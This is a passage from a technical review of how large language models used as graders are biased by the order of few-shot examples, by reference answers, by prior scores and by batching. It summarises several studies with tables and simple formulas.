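$$5\times\frac{\beta_{Hl}-\beta_{Ll}}{0.471}.$$

For GPT-3.5 from January 2024, this is (0.0150 + 0.0207) / 0.471 × 5, or about 0.38 points. The same method, with the counts' standard deviation of 0.816, gives the effect of replacing a low essay with a high one in the first or second position. The last column adds the two effects because replacing the last essay changes both the ending and the mix.

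| Model | High instead of low at the end, same mix | High instead of low in an earlier position | Last essay replaced, low by high |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, June 2023 | 0.27 | 0.01 | 0.28 |
| GPT-3.5, Nov. 2023 | 0.33 | 0.01 | 0.34 |
| GPT-3.5, Jan. 2024 | 0.38 | −0.06 | 0.31 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| GPT-4, Nov. 2023 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| GPT-4, Jan. 2024 | −0.03 | −0.01 | −0.03 |

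In GPT-3.5, scores moved towards the grade of the last example essay, by about 0.3 points for a two-point difference in that grade, and the earlier examples had almost no influence. This is both assimilation and recency, and it agrees with what Zhao and colleagues found for the last label in GPT-3. The models give scores in whole points, so a mean shift of 0.38 would arise if 38 essays in 100 gained one point and the rest did not change. In the June 2023 GPT-4, the effect was in the same direction but about a fifth as large as in the GPT-3.5 of the same date. The two later versions of GPT-4 showed almost no effect.

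A low-scoring last essay shifted the model's scores more than a high-scoring one did. Compared with a medium-scoring last essay, a low-scoring one reduced the scores of the January 2024 GPT-3.5 by 0.28 points, while a high-scoring one raised them by 0.10. The other two versions of GPT-3.5 showed the same imbalance to a lesser degree.

Yoshida defines majority label bias as any effect of the number of examples with a given grade, and reports it in the GPT-3.5 versions too. In the January 2024 version, however, the effect is the opposite of what the name suggests. With the last essay held constant, more low-graded examples went with slightly higher scores, so the earlier essays had a weak contrast effect. In the June 2023 version, medium-graded examples went with higher scores than either high- or low-graded ones, which doesn't fit a simple pull toward or away from the examples' grades.

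### When a low last essay improves agreement

How much a shift of a third of a point matters depends on where the scores were before. Yoshida ran a second regression with QWK in place of the score, and its coefficients convert the same way but without the factor of 5. The table shows the results beside each model's tendency when grading without examples.

| Model | Grading without examples | Change in QWK with a low instead of a high last essay |
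|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, June 2023 | Too generous | +0.09 |
| GPT-3.5, Nov. 2023 | Too harsh | −0.10 |
| GPT-3.5, Jan. 2024 | Too many medium grades | −0.06 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | Fairly balanced | +0.01 |
| GPT-4, Nov. 2023 | Too harsh | +0.01 |
| GPT-4, Jan. 2024 | Too harsh | −0.01 |

Placing a low-scoring essay last among the examples reduced the scores of all three GPT-3.5 versions, but it improved agreement with the experts only in the first version and worsened it in the other two. Yoshida attributes this difference to how severely each model scores, since lower scores bring a model that scores too high closer to the experts and move one that already scores too low further away.

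The formula for QWK in terms of means and variances shows when a new order improves agreement. Let $d$ be the model's mean score minus the human mean, and let the new order add $\delta$ to every score. The squared gap between the means changes from $d^2$ to $(d+\delta)^2$, a difference of $\delta(2d+\delta)$. Agreement improves only if the shift opposes the model's existing error and is less than twice as large. In the ten-essay example from the first section, if the model starts half a point too high, QWK is 0.55, and an order that lowers every score by 0.38 points raises it to 0.66. If the model starts half a point too low, the same order reduces QWK from 0.55 to 0.41.

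This accounts well for the versions from June and November 2023. The January 2024 version is harder to explain, because without examples it gave mostly middle grades and wasn't clearly harsh or generous. Yoshida reports that a low last essay harmed both the November and January versions, but the January version's coefficient for a low last essay is not significant by itself. The evidence is clearer that a high last essay helped this version and a medium one hurt it. That could happen if a high last essay led the model to grade the better essays above the middle, though Yoshida didn't test this.

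Severity also doesn't explain a result for the June 2023 version of GPT-4. Replacing one low example with a medium one raised its QWK by about 0.02, although the mix of examples had no significant effect on its scores. The average score can stay about the same if strong essays score higher and weak ones score lower. Yoshida writes that the severity explanation is incomplete and needs further testing.

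A model's severity without examples may also be a poor guide to its severity with them. In *Automated Assignment Grading with Large Language Models* (2025), a study of six models on a bioinformatics course, the models graded strictly when given only a rubric, leniently when given only graded examples, and in between when given both. A model that is too harsh without examples may therefore not be harsh with them, in which case ending on high-scoring examples would make it too lenient.

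A model's severity also depends on the essays. Kundu and Barbosa (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Good Essay Graders?*, compared ChatGPT and Llama with human raters on ASAP, a set of American school essays, and found that both models graded more harshly than the humans. The June 2023 version of GPT-3.5, however, graded TOEFL11 essays too generously. A teacher therefore can't rely on a model's severity on one set of essays to choose the last example for another.

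*Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) describes another interaction, in which a judge's own leniency combines with an unbalanced mix of labels among its examples to create a risk of inflated scores but not deflated ones. That paper covers the balance of the examples, not their order, and Yoshida's figures don't follow the same pattern. In GPT-3.5, ending the examples with low grades shifted scores more than ending them with high grades, even in the version that was already too generous.

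### Weak points of the design

The evidence for the pull in GPT-3.5 comes from more than a comparison of two orders. Each sequence has only three sets of essays, but 27 of the 81 prompts end with a high-scoring essay and 27 with a low-scoring one, so the quirks of any single last essay partly average out.

Comparing LMH with HML alone is much weaker because the three LMH prompts contain different essays from the three HML prompts, so any gap could come from the essays rather than their order. A stricter design would keep each set of examples fixed and change only their order, as Li and colleagues did in *Order Matters*.

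The significance tests have a related problem. They treat the 72 essays as independent evidence, but all of them were scored with the same 81 prompts. If one of the low example essays happened to pull scores down unusually far, it would affect all 72 essays. The tests therefore indicate how far the result should carry over to new student essays, but they are much weaker evidence of whether it would hold with new example essays. The QWK regression is less vulnerable to this problem because it has one value per prompt, and the last example essay had a significant effect there too, in all three GPT-3.5 versions.

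The grades of the examples explain only a small part of the variation in an essay's score. For GPT-3.5, the average $R^2$, the share of this variation that the regression accounts for, was between 0.20 and 0.24. Most of the rest must come from which essays were in the prompt, effects of their order that the regression leaves out, or chance. For GPT-4, the averages range from 0.14 to 0.30 but are hard to interpret, because some essays got the same score with every prompt and so had no variation to explain.

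The equation also gives the first and second positions the same weight, so it predicts identical scores for LMH and MLH. A primacy effect among the earlier essays would therefore go unnoticed. With nine essays per question, the study can't show whether the order effect depends on the topic or on how close an essay is to the border between two grades.

The near-zero results for the later GPT-4 versions are based on average printed scores, so reordering could still cause small shifts in the probabilities, or shifts that cancel out in the average.

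### A reordering test on Austrian school-leaving exams

Yoshida's six models are several generations old, and few researchers have repeated the experiment on newer ones. The closest follow-up with real essays is *Evaluating Austrian A-Level German Essays with Large Language Models* (Kubesch, Huber and Havas, 2026). The researchers had 101 exams, each with two texts and marks from one human grader, on the Austrian scale where 1 is the best grade and 5 is a fail. They tried four open models and continued with Llama 3.3, which has 70 billion parameters; one of the other three gave nearly every text a 3.

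The study's few-shot prompt is a conversation in which the model predicts the grade of each reference text and is then shown the correct one, before it grades the student's exam. The model graded the exams too harshly when five reference texts ran from best to worst, and too generously when they ran from worst to best. Both results are consistent with scores being pulled towards the last grade shown.

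The team also tried two mixed orders, 1-5-2-4-3 and 1-5-3, to cancel the skew, but these did worse on good and bad texts. This is also consistent with a recency effect, which would pull the grades of strong and weak exams towards the middle because both orders end with an average text. Earlier, when the team chose reference texts for their similarity to the exam, they noticed that very good or very bad ones skewed the grades towards the latest texts shown.

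<br>

The evidence is thin, though. Kubesch and colleagues describe these comparisons in words and give no figures for the shift. They used test runs on a small set of exams, because one pass over all 101 could take a whole day, and ran most setups only once. The conversational format may also explain the harsher grading. In early trials Llama 3.3 gave only grades from 2 to 4, so it probably graded the failed reference text too leniently and was then corrected toward a stricter grade. When the failed text came last, this was the final correction before the exam, and the model may have been responding to it rather than to the position of the grade.

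The experiment on the full set used the order from best to worst, which had been the most stable in the test runs. The final grades had a QWK of 0.40 with three reference texts, 0.25 with five, and 0.29 with none. The model's final grade matched the human's in about a quarter of exams or fewer in all three setups. An order effect of a third of a point would be one of several errors in such a grader.

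### Ten newer models on a five-level scale

For most of the newer models, the closest evidence comes from film reviews. In *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave ten models from seven companies the SST-5 task, which uses a scale from 1 ("very negative") to 5 ("very positive"). The prompt contained 25 labelled sentences, five for each level. The researchers put them in four orders (original, negative to positive, positive to negative, and random) and counted an answer as flipped if any order changed it. The second column of figures shows how many answers changed when they ran the same prompt twice at a temperature of 0.7.

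| Model | Answers changed by the order of examples, temperature 0 | Answers changed between two identical runs, temperature 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.0% | 4.5% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 12.0% | 13.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 18.0% | 5.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24.0% | 5.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 24.5% | 6.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 29.0% | 7.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 30.0% | 13.0% |
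| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 30.5% | 16.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 33.0% | 6.0% |

Example order still affects newer models, but these figures overstate the effect of a single reordering, because testing four orders gives each answer three chances to change. For GPT-5.4, at least one of the three rearrangements must have changed at least 6% of the answers, and none can have changed more than 18%. With 200 test sentences, each figure is also uncertain by about five percentage points either way.

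Some of the flips may be random. Wang and colleagues attribute all of them to order, reasoning that a model at temperature 0 always gives the same answer to the same prompt, but models that run on a company's servers don't always do so. They compared flips with random variation only in a separate test, where they reversed the meaning of the numbers 1 to 5. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the flips by Claude Sonnet 4.5, which never changed its answer between identical runs, but it remains plausible for Qwen3.7-Plus.

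The study reports how many answers changed but not whether they moved towards the last label, so it can't confirm a recency effect. Its results also can't be compared with Yoshida's to show a trend over time, because Yoshida measured GPT-4's average score, which hardly varied with the last essay, while this study counted individual changes, which affected up to 18% of GPT-5.4's answers.

Further tests on the small open model Qwen3-8B suggest that essay prompts with few examples are less sensitive to example order. Using one example per level instead of five reduced the flip rate between a random and a sorted order by 17 points when the sorted order ended with the most positive sentences, and by 7 when it ended with the most negative. With five per level, a sorted prompt ends in five identical labels in a row, a much stronger signal than a single high-scoring essay. Merging the five levels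 into three cut the flip rate by 32 and 26 points, respectively. Part of this drop is expected, because a coarser scale usually lowers flip rates.

The placement of the examples mattered even more for some models. Moving them after the sentence to be labelled, or splitting them around it, changed 61.5% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers, and placing them all after the sentence reduced its accuracy by 26 points. Yoshida's template also puts the new essay first, but it ends with a reminder of the output format, while the prompts in this test stopped after the last example. That abrupt ending may have caused most of the loss.

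### Random choice of examples

Graders of a new exam often pick their examples at random, which changes both the essays and their order. *S-GRADES* (Seuti and Ray Choudhury, 2026) measured this combined variation with GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Scout. Each model graded the ASAP essays three times at temperature 0, each time with a different random draw of five graded essays as examples. QWK averaged between 0.94 and 0.95, and its standard deviation over the three draws was 0.005 for Gemini, 0.010 for GPT-4o mini and 0.011 for Llama.

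The result is mildly reassuring, because a large effect of order on agreement should have shown up in this variation. But three draws give only a rough estimate, and random draws seldom produce the sorted sequences that shift scores most. The measure may also be insensitive. ASAP combines eight sets of essays with scales as different as 0 to 3 and 0 to 60. If the QWK pools all of them, most of the agreement comes from using the right scale for each set, and a shift of one point on the shortest scale would barely change it.

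Seuti and Ray Choudhury conclude that the choice of examples doesn't substantially change the outcome on ASAP, but they also list as a limitation that performance varied substantially with the random draw of examples. Their ASAP figures support their conclusion. They ran this test only on ASAP, so it is unknown whether results are stable in short-answer grading.

Examples from the wrong task did far more damage than reordering. When the five examples came from a newer essay collection scored from 0 to 6, Llama 4 Scout's QWK on ASAP fell by 96%, while GPT-4o mini's fell by 5% and Gemini's rose by 9%. Using graded essays as examples for short answers reduced QWK by 13% to 76%, depending on the model. The order of well-chosen examples therefore seems less important for agreement, though it may still matter to a student whose grade changes.

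### Other parts of the prompt

*Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Essay Scoring is Model-Specific* (Corsi, Marcoci and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, the most recent models to appear in a controlled essay-scoring experiment, on 153 psychology essays from three British universities. The experiment varied the detail of the marking criteria, the "calibration" and the scoring procedure, with three versions of each, and covered all 27 combinations. None of the calibration versions contains graded examples. One gives the share of students who usually get each class of mark, such as about 25% for a First, and another adds a warning that language models crowd their scores in the middle. The experiment therefore provides no evidence on example order in these three models.

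The study does show that language models remain sensitive to prompts in general. At each university, the typical error differed by 4 to 5 points on a percentage scale between the best and worst combinations. The worst combinations were less accurate than giving every essay the average mark. Corsi and colleagues picked the best and worst after seeing the results, which exaggerates the gap.

The models also responded to different parts of the prompt. The calibration text accounted for 24% of the variation in Claude's error between prompts but had no significant effect on the other two models. Gemini depended mostly on the marking criteria and GPT-5.4 on the scoring procedure. The best combination differed between universities. If the effect of example order varies in the same way, a result for one model and one set of essays will be a poor guide to others, as the contrast between Yoshida's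 GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 versions already suggests.

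## Experiments that add one score or reference answer to the prompt

Adding one scored item to a prompt that had none can show whether the model's scores move towards or away from the added score, which reordering alone can't. But the added item usually contains text as well as a number, and a judge may have good reason to use that text.

### A reference answer with a score from 1 to 5

Li and colleagues asked language models to grade answers from 1 to 5. Each prompt contained a question, the answer to grade, and a reference answer to the same question with its score. The comparison prompt had no reference answer. The answers came from two human-graded datasets, BiGGen Bench (2,780 answers) and FLASK (2,001), which both supply a reference answer worth a 5 for each question. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o produced the reference answers for lower scores. One model wrote an answer to fit the rubric's description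 of a given score, such as a 2, and the other checked it, repeating the process until an answer passed.

The next table shows what the score-5 reference changed. The average change covers only the scores that flipped.

| Judge | BiGGen Bench: scores changed | Average change, in points | FLASK: scores changed | Average change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45.5% | 1.2 | 45.6% | 1.6 |
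| DeepSeek-V3 | 39.0% | 1.2 | 45.1% | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 37.6% | 2.0 | 44.6% | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36.5% | 1.2 | 40.5% | 1.4 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 35.4% | 1.1 | 48.6% | 1.3 |

For GPT-4o, this effect is about twice as large as that of listing the rubric's levels in reverse. For Qwen3-8B on BiGGen Bench, reversing the rubric had the larger effect, changing 46.2% of the model's scores.

Although adding a reference changed many scores, the score-5 reference gave the best or nearly the best correlation with the human scores on both collections. For GPT-4o, the rank correlation rose from 0.567 without a reference to 0.605 with a score-5 reference on BiGGen Bench, and from 0.553 to 0.634 on FLASK. The results with a reference used the majority of three runs, which may account for part of the gain. A changed score is not always an error, since a judge that sees a correct answer can catch mistakes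 it would otherwise miss. GPT-4o ranked the answers better with the reference, but its scores may still have been too high or too low overall, because a uniform shift doesn't change the correlation.

When the reference had a score of 1 to 4, DeepSeek-V3 and both Qwen3 models tended to give the same score to the answers they judged. A reference with a score of 2 is a reason to give a 2 to answers of similar quality, but it isn't evidence of how common such answers are. Li and colleagues found no comparable effect with score-5 references. One possible reason is that some judges could not raise their scores much. DeepSeek-V3 gave more than half of the answers a 5 even without a reference.

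The experiment can't separate the effect of the score from the effect of the text, because references with different scores were also different answers. Attaching several scores to the same reference text would isolate the score's effect. The references also answered the question being evaluated, unlike the 4-point example that shifted unrelated scores in the team's financial assistant. A few-shot prompt for essays falls between these two cases, since the example essays share the new essay's topic but no single answer is correct.

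### An earlier score for the same text

Some software revises a text and has a judge model score it again until it passes, and the judge's prompt may still contain the score from the previous round. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested how such a score affects the judge's scoring. They had GPT-5.2 write 20 texts that were competent but not exceptional, five each of summaries, code reviews, creative writing and factual answers. Judges scored them from 0 to 5, with a pass mark of 4.0.

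Each text appeared unchanged in three prompts. One had no information about earlier rounds, one said that the text was a revision, and one added an attempt number and a prior score, which the researchers drew at random between 0 and 3.99. They ran eight models at four temperatures with 100 repeats, for a total of 192,000 calls, of which 185,271 gave a usable score.

The table compares the prompt with a prior score to the one without any history.

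| Model | Change in mean score | 95% interval | Change in share of texts that pass, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −1.14 to −0.25 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −0.46 to −0.36 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −0.33 to −0.22 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −0.30 to −0.21 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.23 | −0.32 to −0.15 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −0.13 to 0.00 | −5.7 |
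| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | −0.05 to 0.00 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | −0.05 to +0.04 | +4.2 |

Seven of the eight intervals lie below zero, two of them barely. The intervals show how much the averages depend on the choice of texts. Claude's interval is wide because its scores fell much more on some texts than on others, and thousands of repeated calls can't make up for having only 20 texts. The pass rate rose for the two larger Llama models, but the increases are within the uncertainty.

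The effect on the pass rate depends on how many scores lie near 4.0. Gemma's mean score fell by less than 0.1, yet its pass rate fell by almost 6 percentage points. Llama 3.2 3B's mean shifted much more, but its pass rate fell less. Model size does not predict the effect either, since only the smallest Llama model reacted strongly. Scores for code reviews fell by only 0.05 on average, while those for the other three kinds of text fell by about 0.3.

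Many of the texts scored close to 5 without a history, so their scores had more room to fall than to rise. To check whether this explains the result, Kapetanovic and colleagues looked at the 60 combinations of model and text with a normal score between 3.0 and 4.5. Scores still fell in 50 of them, and the average drop across all 60 was 0.23.

### Whether the number itself pulled the scores

Kapetanovic and colleagues call the effect anchoring, but their main experiment allows other explanations. Every prior score was a fail and most of the texts deserved a higher one, so a judge that moved towards the prior score would lower its own. A judge would also give a lower score if it took the earlier fail as evidence of a hidden fault, or if it was stricter with revisions. A prior score of 4.8 for a text that deserves 4.0 would help to separate these explanations, because only a pull towards the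 number clearly predicts a rise. The researchers left such scores out because a text that passes doesn't return for another round. They also point out that their prompt adds an attempt number along with the score, so even the comparison with the revision-only prompt doesn't isolate the effect of the score.

The size of the prior score provides another test. Suppose that the judge averages its own assessment $x$ with the prior score $a$, giving the prior a weight of $w$:

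$$\text{score}=(1-w)\,x+w\,a,\qquad \text{shift}=-w\,(x-a).$$

A prior score of 1 should then lower the model's score more than a prior score of 3.9, and each extra point in the prior score should add $w$ points to the model's score. If only the presence of an earlier fail matters, how low the failing score was should make no difference.

Two small probes of GPT-4.1 used prior scores of 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.9. On one summary, the average score fell from 4.25 with no history to 3.82 with a prior score in the prompt. The priors average 2.475, so the formula gives a weight of 0.43/1.77, or about 0.24, close to the measured slope of 0.27 points per point of prior score. On a line with that slope, the summary scores about 3.4 after a prior of 1.0 and about 4.2 after a prior of 3.9, which is almost its score with no history. The size of the prior score therefore seems to explain most of the fall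 on this summary.

The other probe, on a piece of creative writing, seems to show the opposite. The average score was 5.00 with no history, 4.80 when the prompt called the text a revision, and 4.36 when it gave a prior score. The probability that the score began with a "5" fell from 93% to practically zero, while the probability of a "4" rose from 7% to practically 100%. The resulting probabilities were almost the same for all four prior scores. Kapetanovic and colleagues infer a threshold-like response, in which the score depends on whether there is a history and hardly on the size of the prior score.

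However, the judge could give decimal scores, and 4.1 and 4.8 have the same first digit. The averaging formula gives a weight of about 0.25 here and predicts scores from about 4.0 (lowest prior) to 4.7 (highest prior), which all begin with a 4. The digit probabilities therefore can't rule out a steady pull. Similar probes of three Llama models add little, because the two larger ones barely reacted to the history and the smallest lost only 0.12 points.

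### Wrong labels in a compliance system

Another experiment avoids the problem that every earlier verdict was low. Infobip, the communications company where the researchers work, checks whether messages in advertising campaigns follow the rules. Humans had labelled 441 messages as compliant, drifting or prohibited, and an older classifier had classified about half of them correctly.

GPT-4.1 first re-examined the classifier's 222 errors. It corrected 21.6% of them with no history and 23.0% when the prompt only called the case a revision. When the prompt also contained the classifier's wrong label, the model corrected 11.3%, which is 48% fewer than with no history. The revision note had practically no effect here, so the label is the most likely cause of the drop, although the attempt number changed too.

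For the 219 messages that the classifier had got right, the researchers picked one of the two wrong labels at random and presented it as the earlier verdict. Accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%, while agreement with the suggested label rose from 11.4% to 18.7%. Of the 167 messages that GPT-4.1 had labelled correctly without a history, 17 (10.2%) switched to the suggested label. The correct label for all 219 was either drifting or prohibited, so the suggested label was sometimes too lenient and sometimes too strict. General strictness therefore can't explain why the answers moved towards it. This is the study's clearest evidence that later verdicts move towards an earlier one.

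Following an earlier verdict can be sensible if its source is reliable. A judge told that the classifier was wrong half of the time would have had little reason to follow its labels, but the prompts presented the invented labels as genuine.

### Step-by-step reasoning and a warning

Kapetanovic and colleagues also tried adding two instructions to the prompt. One was to analyze each criterion before scoring, and the other was to disregard prior scores, attempt numbers and the fact of revision. The figures below are for GPT-4.1 on the single summary. The last column gives the change in score for each extra point in the prior score.

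| Prompt | Score with no history | Score with a prior score | Shift | Change per point of prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 4.25 | 3.82 | −0.43 | +0.27 |
| Step-by-step analysis | 4.46 | 3.83 | −0.63 | +0.51 |
| Warning | 4.50 | 4.04 | −0.46 | −0.01 |

With the warning, the value of the prior score no longer affected the new score, but the new score fell as far as it did without the warning. So GPT-4.1 seems to have stopped using the number while still reacting to something else in the history. Step-by-step analysis made the new score depend almost twice as much on the prior score. Both additions also raised the score when there was no history, so they made the judge more lenient by themselves.

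On the compliance messages, by contrast, accuracy with the warning was 74.4% both with and without the invented label, and only 4.3% of the correct answers switched to that label. Step-by-step analysis cut accuracy to 68.0% even without a label and to 62.6% with one. On the classifier's errors, both additions increased corrections, but the history still reduced them from 36.9% to 22.5% with step-by-step analysis and from 29.7% to 22.5% with the warning. A warning may help when a prompt has to include an earlier verdict, but leaving the verdict out is safer.

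### One scored example and the best of four answers

Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, added a scored example to the prompt, hoping to steady the judge's scores. They used 1,753 questions from RewardBench 2, a test in which a judge scores four answers from 1 to 10 and should give the correct one the highest score. A tie for first place counts as wrong. The example was another question with one answer and the score that GPT-5.4, which was also the judge, had given it.

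| Scored example in the prompt | Accuracy, one run | Accuracy, mean of eight runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7% | 81.5% |
| A correct answer | 72.4% | 81.0% |
| An incorrect answer | 73.8% | 81.7% |
| One of each | 72.8% | 81.5% |
| An example from another category | 72.4% | 81.7% |

With one run, the examples raised accuracy by 0.7 to 2.1 points. The baseline alone has a margin of error of 2.1 points, so the smaller gains could be chance. An example from another category did as well as a correct answer from the same category, which suggests that any benefit came from showing the scale in use. With eight runs averaged, the examples made no real difference.

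These results can't show whether the example made GPT-5.4 harsher or more generous. The same example accompanied all four answers to a question, and an equal shift in their scores doesn't change which answer wins. The shift could even vary between questions unnoticed, because the test only compares answers to the same question. It would affect the results only at the ends of the scale. For example, if scores of 9 and 10 would both rise by two points, the scale caps both at 10, and the tie counts as an error. So the finding that examples are harmless, or slightly useful, for choosing the best answer doesn't extend to grading, where the level of each score matters.

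Repeated sampling has a similar limit. Lail and Markham ran the judge at a temperature of 1, and averaging eight runs raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by almost 10 points, partly because ties for first place fell from 20.4% to 4.5%. Three runs already gave 78.4%. Smaller models gained more, with GPT-5.4 mini rising from 64.8% to 79.2%. The reason is that the random part of a score shrinks as the runs accumulate. If one run has a random variance of $\sigma^2$ and the prompt shifts every score by $b$, the mean of $k$ runs has

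$$\text{variance}=\frac{\sigma^2}{k},\qquad \text{bias}=b.$$

Eight runs of the same prompt therefore give a steadier score with the same bias.

Averaging raised accuracy from 72.5% to 77.1% even at temperature 0, so identical prompts must have received different scores there too. Some of the score changes that Li and colleagues counted at temperature 0 may therefore be due to chance, although chance alone wouldn't make scores agree better with human graders.

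Adding a sentence to the prompt about what the judge should check, such as the mathematical reasoning or the factual claims, improved accuracy more than adding a scored example. Overall accuracy with the added sentence was 74.7% for one run and 83.6% for eight.

### Numbers in estimation questions

Psychologists' anchoring experiments ask for an estimate instead of a grade, so they have no rubric or example text. Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, gave language models 100 such questions. For 60 of them, the model first had to say whether the answer was higher or lower than a given number (for example, whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords) and then give its own estimate. The other 40 began with an irrelevant number, such as a slot machine result before a question about a pelican's weight.

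For the higher-or-lower questions, the researchers ran each prompt 100 times with a high anchor and 100 times with a low one, and calculated

$$\text{anchoring index}=\left|\frac{\text{median}_{high}-\text{median}_{low}}{\text{anchor}_{high}-\text{anchor}_{low}}\right|.$$

If anchors of 500 and 2,500 lead to median estimates of 700 and 1,500, the index is 0.4. People's index is typically 0.4 to 0.6. Huang and colleagues counted a question as anchored if its index was above 0.4 and the difference was statistically significant. For the irrelevant numbers, they required a significant difference and an average change of more than 20% from the estimate without the number.

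| Model | Anchored, higher-or-lower questions | Anchored, irrelevant numbers | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 63.0% | 34.2% | 51.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 48.3% | 20.0% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.3% | 29.0% | 34.7% |
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 12.8% | 27.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 31.7% | 15.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 33.3% | 5.0% | 22.0% |

The two models that reason before answering, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B, had the lowest totals of the eleven models. Irrelevant numbers generally had less effect than related ones, but the two columns use different criteria and are only roughly comparable. Both measures ignore the direction of the change, so the percentages include any contrast effects, in which an estimate moves away from the anchor.

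Huang and colleagues then tried several remedies on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Asking the models to think carefully didn't help, and background knowledge raised Llama's share of anchored questions from 34.7% to 50.5%. The best remedy made the model set out a standard for its answer before answering. It reduced Llama's share to 24.7% but left Qwen's at about 40%.

A higher-or-lower question may be a hint that the number is near the truth. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, varied this hint while keeping the number the same. Each of 50 factual questions came with a number that was too high or too low by a factor of 1.5. The prompt presented it either as the output of a random-number generator or as a figure from a reliable reference source. The index is like the one above, but it uses a logarithmic scale and can be positive or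 negative. A value of 0 means no influence, and 1 means that the estimate moves fully with the number.

| Model | Pull of a random number | Extra pull of a "reliable" source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 | −0.03 | +0.46 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +0.02 | +0.47 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low setting | +0.04 | +0.18 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high setting | +0.03 | −0.03 |

The random number had almost no influence on these recent models. When the same number came from a supposedly reliable source, estimates from GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 shifted nearly half as far as the number did. The high number was 2.25 times the low one, so GPT-6.1's estimates were typically about 40% higher after the high number than after the low one. Most of these comparisons are exploratory. A model that can answer correctly without the number can be unaffected by either kind, which may explain Gemini's result at the high setting.

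Knowledge made an even larger difference in Bose's *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), where the open model gpt-oss-120B completely ignored anchors on facts but almost repeated them for invented quantities. Bose notes that this could be rational, because the anchor is the only information available about an invented quantity. But confidence may matter more than accuracy. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Owusu and Feldman in which models resisted anchors when confidently wrong and were swayed when right but unsure. Essay grades are less certain than most facts, so a judge that ignores a random number in a factual question may still follow a grade in an essay prompt.

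### When a scored reference informs and when it distorts

A scored reference can show a judge what a good answer contains and how strictly to grade. The score-5 references in Li and colleagues' experiment mainly showed what a good answer contains. The instructions around a reference also matter. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) found that just including a reference answer brought modest gains when judges compared two answers. Telling the judge to assess which answer was closer to the reference in quality and content worked clearly better.

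Besides following a reference's score too closely, a judge may give too little weight to its text. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) describes tests in which researchers replaced the correct reference answer with a wrong one and asked judges to grade by it. The judges often relied on their own knowledge instead, which made their grades unreliable, and common changes to the prompt didn't fix this.

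A graded example gives the judge new information about how strict to be only if its grade differs from the one the judge would have given. Suppose a teacher gave an example essay a 4 and the judge alone would give it a 3. The judge is then probably too harsh and should raise its scores for new essays. If the judge would also have given the example a 4, there is no reason to raise them. An experimenter could first have the judge score the examples without their grades, then test whether its scores for new essays shift with the gap between the two grades, which would be justified, or with the example's grade itself, which would be a distortion.

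By this standard, Lail and Markham's examples gave the judge almost no new information about how strictly to score, because the judge had scored them itself. The reference answers worth 1 to 4 probably added little either, since two strong models had both rated each one as fitting its score. The pull towards those scores therefore looks like distortion. The random prior scores contained no information about the texts, although the judges could not have detected this.

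## Studies of grading many answers in one prompt or conversation

A teacher can have a model grade many answers in one prompt, called a batch, or one after another in a single conversation. The rubric then appears once instead of once per answer, which saves money. But each grade the model writes stays in its context and becomes the latest graded example for the next answer. The model therefore produces most of the example grades itself, including any mistaken ones, whereas someone else supplied them in the experiments described so far.

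### The same answer in different batches

Grading a batch of items in one prompt assumes that an item's grade doesn't depend on the other items or on its position among them. In *Judged in Company*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) call this assumption separability.

Xie and Alanwar used three tasks with 2,000 items each: rating the harm in social-media comments, grading short science answers, and guessing the star rating that goes with a review. They also treated each grade as a yes-or-no decision, which for the science answers was whether the model called the answer correct rather than partially correct or incorrect. Five open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters graded every item alone and then in batches of 25, writing the 25 grades one after another. The items were divided into batches at random three times, so each item had three different sets of neighbours.

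One student wrote "His optimum condition is in his range of tolerance", which matches the reference answer apart from the pronouns. Qwen3-4B marked the answer correct when grading it alone, partially correct in two of the three batches, and correct in the other. It gave each of these verdicts a probability of at least 85%.

Any alteration of a prompt would change some results, so the researchers also kept the batches the same and renamed the items' labels, reworded the instruction, or ran the prompts one at a time to measure numerical noise. The table shows the largest of these three effects beside the effect of new random batches. The last four models are larger and were tested later.

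| Model | Harm: new batches | Harm: trivial change | Science answers: new batches | Science answers: trivial change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 13.3% | 4.6% | 12.9% | 4.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.5% | 6.2% | 11.7% | 4.6% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 13.0% | 4.4% | 10.7% | 4.2% |
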